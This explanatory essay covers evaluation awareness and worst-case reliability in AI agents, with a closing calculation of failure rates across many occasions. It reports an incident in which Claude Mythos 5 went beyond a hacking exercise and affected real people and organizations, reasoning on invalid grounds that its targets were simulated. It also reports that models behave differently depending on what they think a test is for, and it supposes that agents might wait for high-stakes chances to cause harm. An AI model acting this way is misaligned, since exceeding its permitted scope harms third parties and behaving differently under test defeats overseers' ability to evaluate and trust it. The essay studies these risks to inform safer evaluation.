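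In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that reviewers connected such signs to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and cheema argues that the company should measure how far it does.

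*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the simple worry that models behave differently just because they know they are being tested. The study compared six models on long agent tasks in which the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, raising it if the stated purpose was correct and lowering it if the purpose was wrong.

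These findings suggest that a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than simply being tested. This may also explain Fable 5.2's response to the added line, which hinted at the benchmark's purpose by mentioning that it measured behavior. The result is reassuring for ordinary work, since the tests made the models look less safe than they were in use. It is less reassuring for decisive situations, because the comparison covered everyday decisions, and a model whose behavior depends on what it thinks a situation is for could also misjudge an unprecedented one.

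Models have already made the opposite mistake, treating real people as part of a test. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

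Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

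So a belief that nothing is real can't fully explain the attacks, and may sometimes have been an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behavior as evidence against a model even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. This also makes sense for decisive situations, because a model that dismisses real consequences as simulated could do so when they are irreversible.

Developers have other ways to look for such problems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which investigators try to provoke bad behavior. Monitoring real use avoids the artificial conditions of a test, but it would record a decisive choice only as the model was making it.

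### Average and worst-case reliability

A large improvement in average reliability can leave a high chance of at least one failure. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent occasions, the chance of one or more failures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one system fails 12% of the time and another fails 6% of the time. These figures match the percentage points of accuracy that most ImageNet models and CLIP, respectively, lose on ImageNetV2, but they aren't estimates of any AI system's failure rate. Over 20 occasions, the chance of at least one failure is 92% for the first system and 71% for the second. Halving the failure rate is a great improvement for sorting photographs, but it is much less useful when even one failure is unacceptable.

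To keep the chance of any failure over 20 occasions below 1%, the failure rate per occasion would have to be about 0.05%. Developers would need roughly 6,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident of a rate that low, and the tests would have to resemble the occasions that matter. Carlsmith agrees that systems able to destroy the world need far higher standards of reliability than image models do.

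The calculation treats harmful choices like classification errors, but they may not follow the same pattern. A classifier's chance of misreading a sketch doesn't depend on how much damage the mistake would do, but an agent's chance of choosing a harmful action might, because the action could serve its aims better when the stakes are higher. An agent that wanted to cause harm could also wait for a good opportunity, while a classifier can't choose which images it receives. The agent's failures would then cluster in situations that have almost no weight in an average over ordinary tasks.

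Choices can also be more reliable than classifications. A person who sometimes misreads handwriting may never consider robbing a friend. Carlsmith says he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, even though the friend has never had the chance. If a model firmly rejects whole categories of action, it could make harmful choices far less often than ordinary mistakes. Many of its failures on strange inputs might also be harmless confusion rather than competent attempts to take control.

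Carlsmith also suggests that if a few copies of a system go wrong on strange inputs, developers could use the others to help deal with them. That works best when the copies fail independently. Suppose instead that a model always fails in 6% of the kinds of situation it might face, and that 20 copies all face the same kind. The average is still 1.2 failures in 20, and the chance of at least one failure is 6%, down from 71% when failures are independent. But if one copy fails, all 20 do, so developers have no working copy to help.
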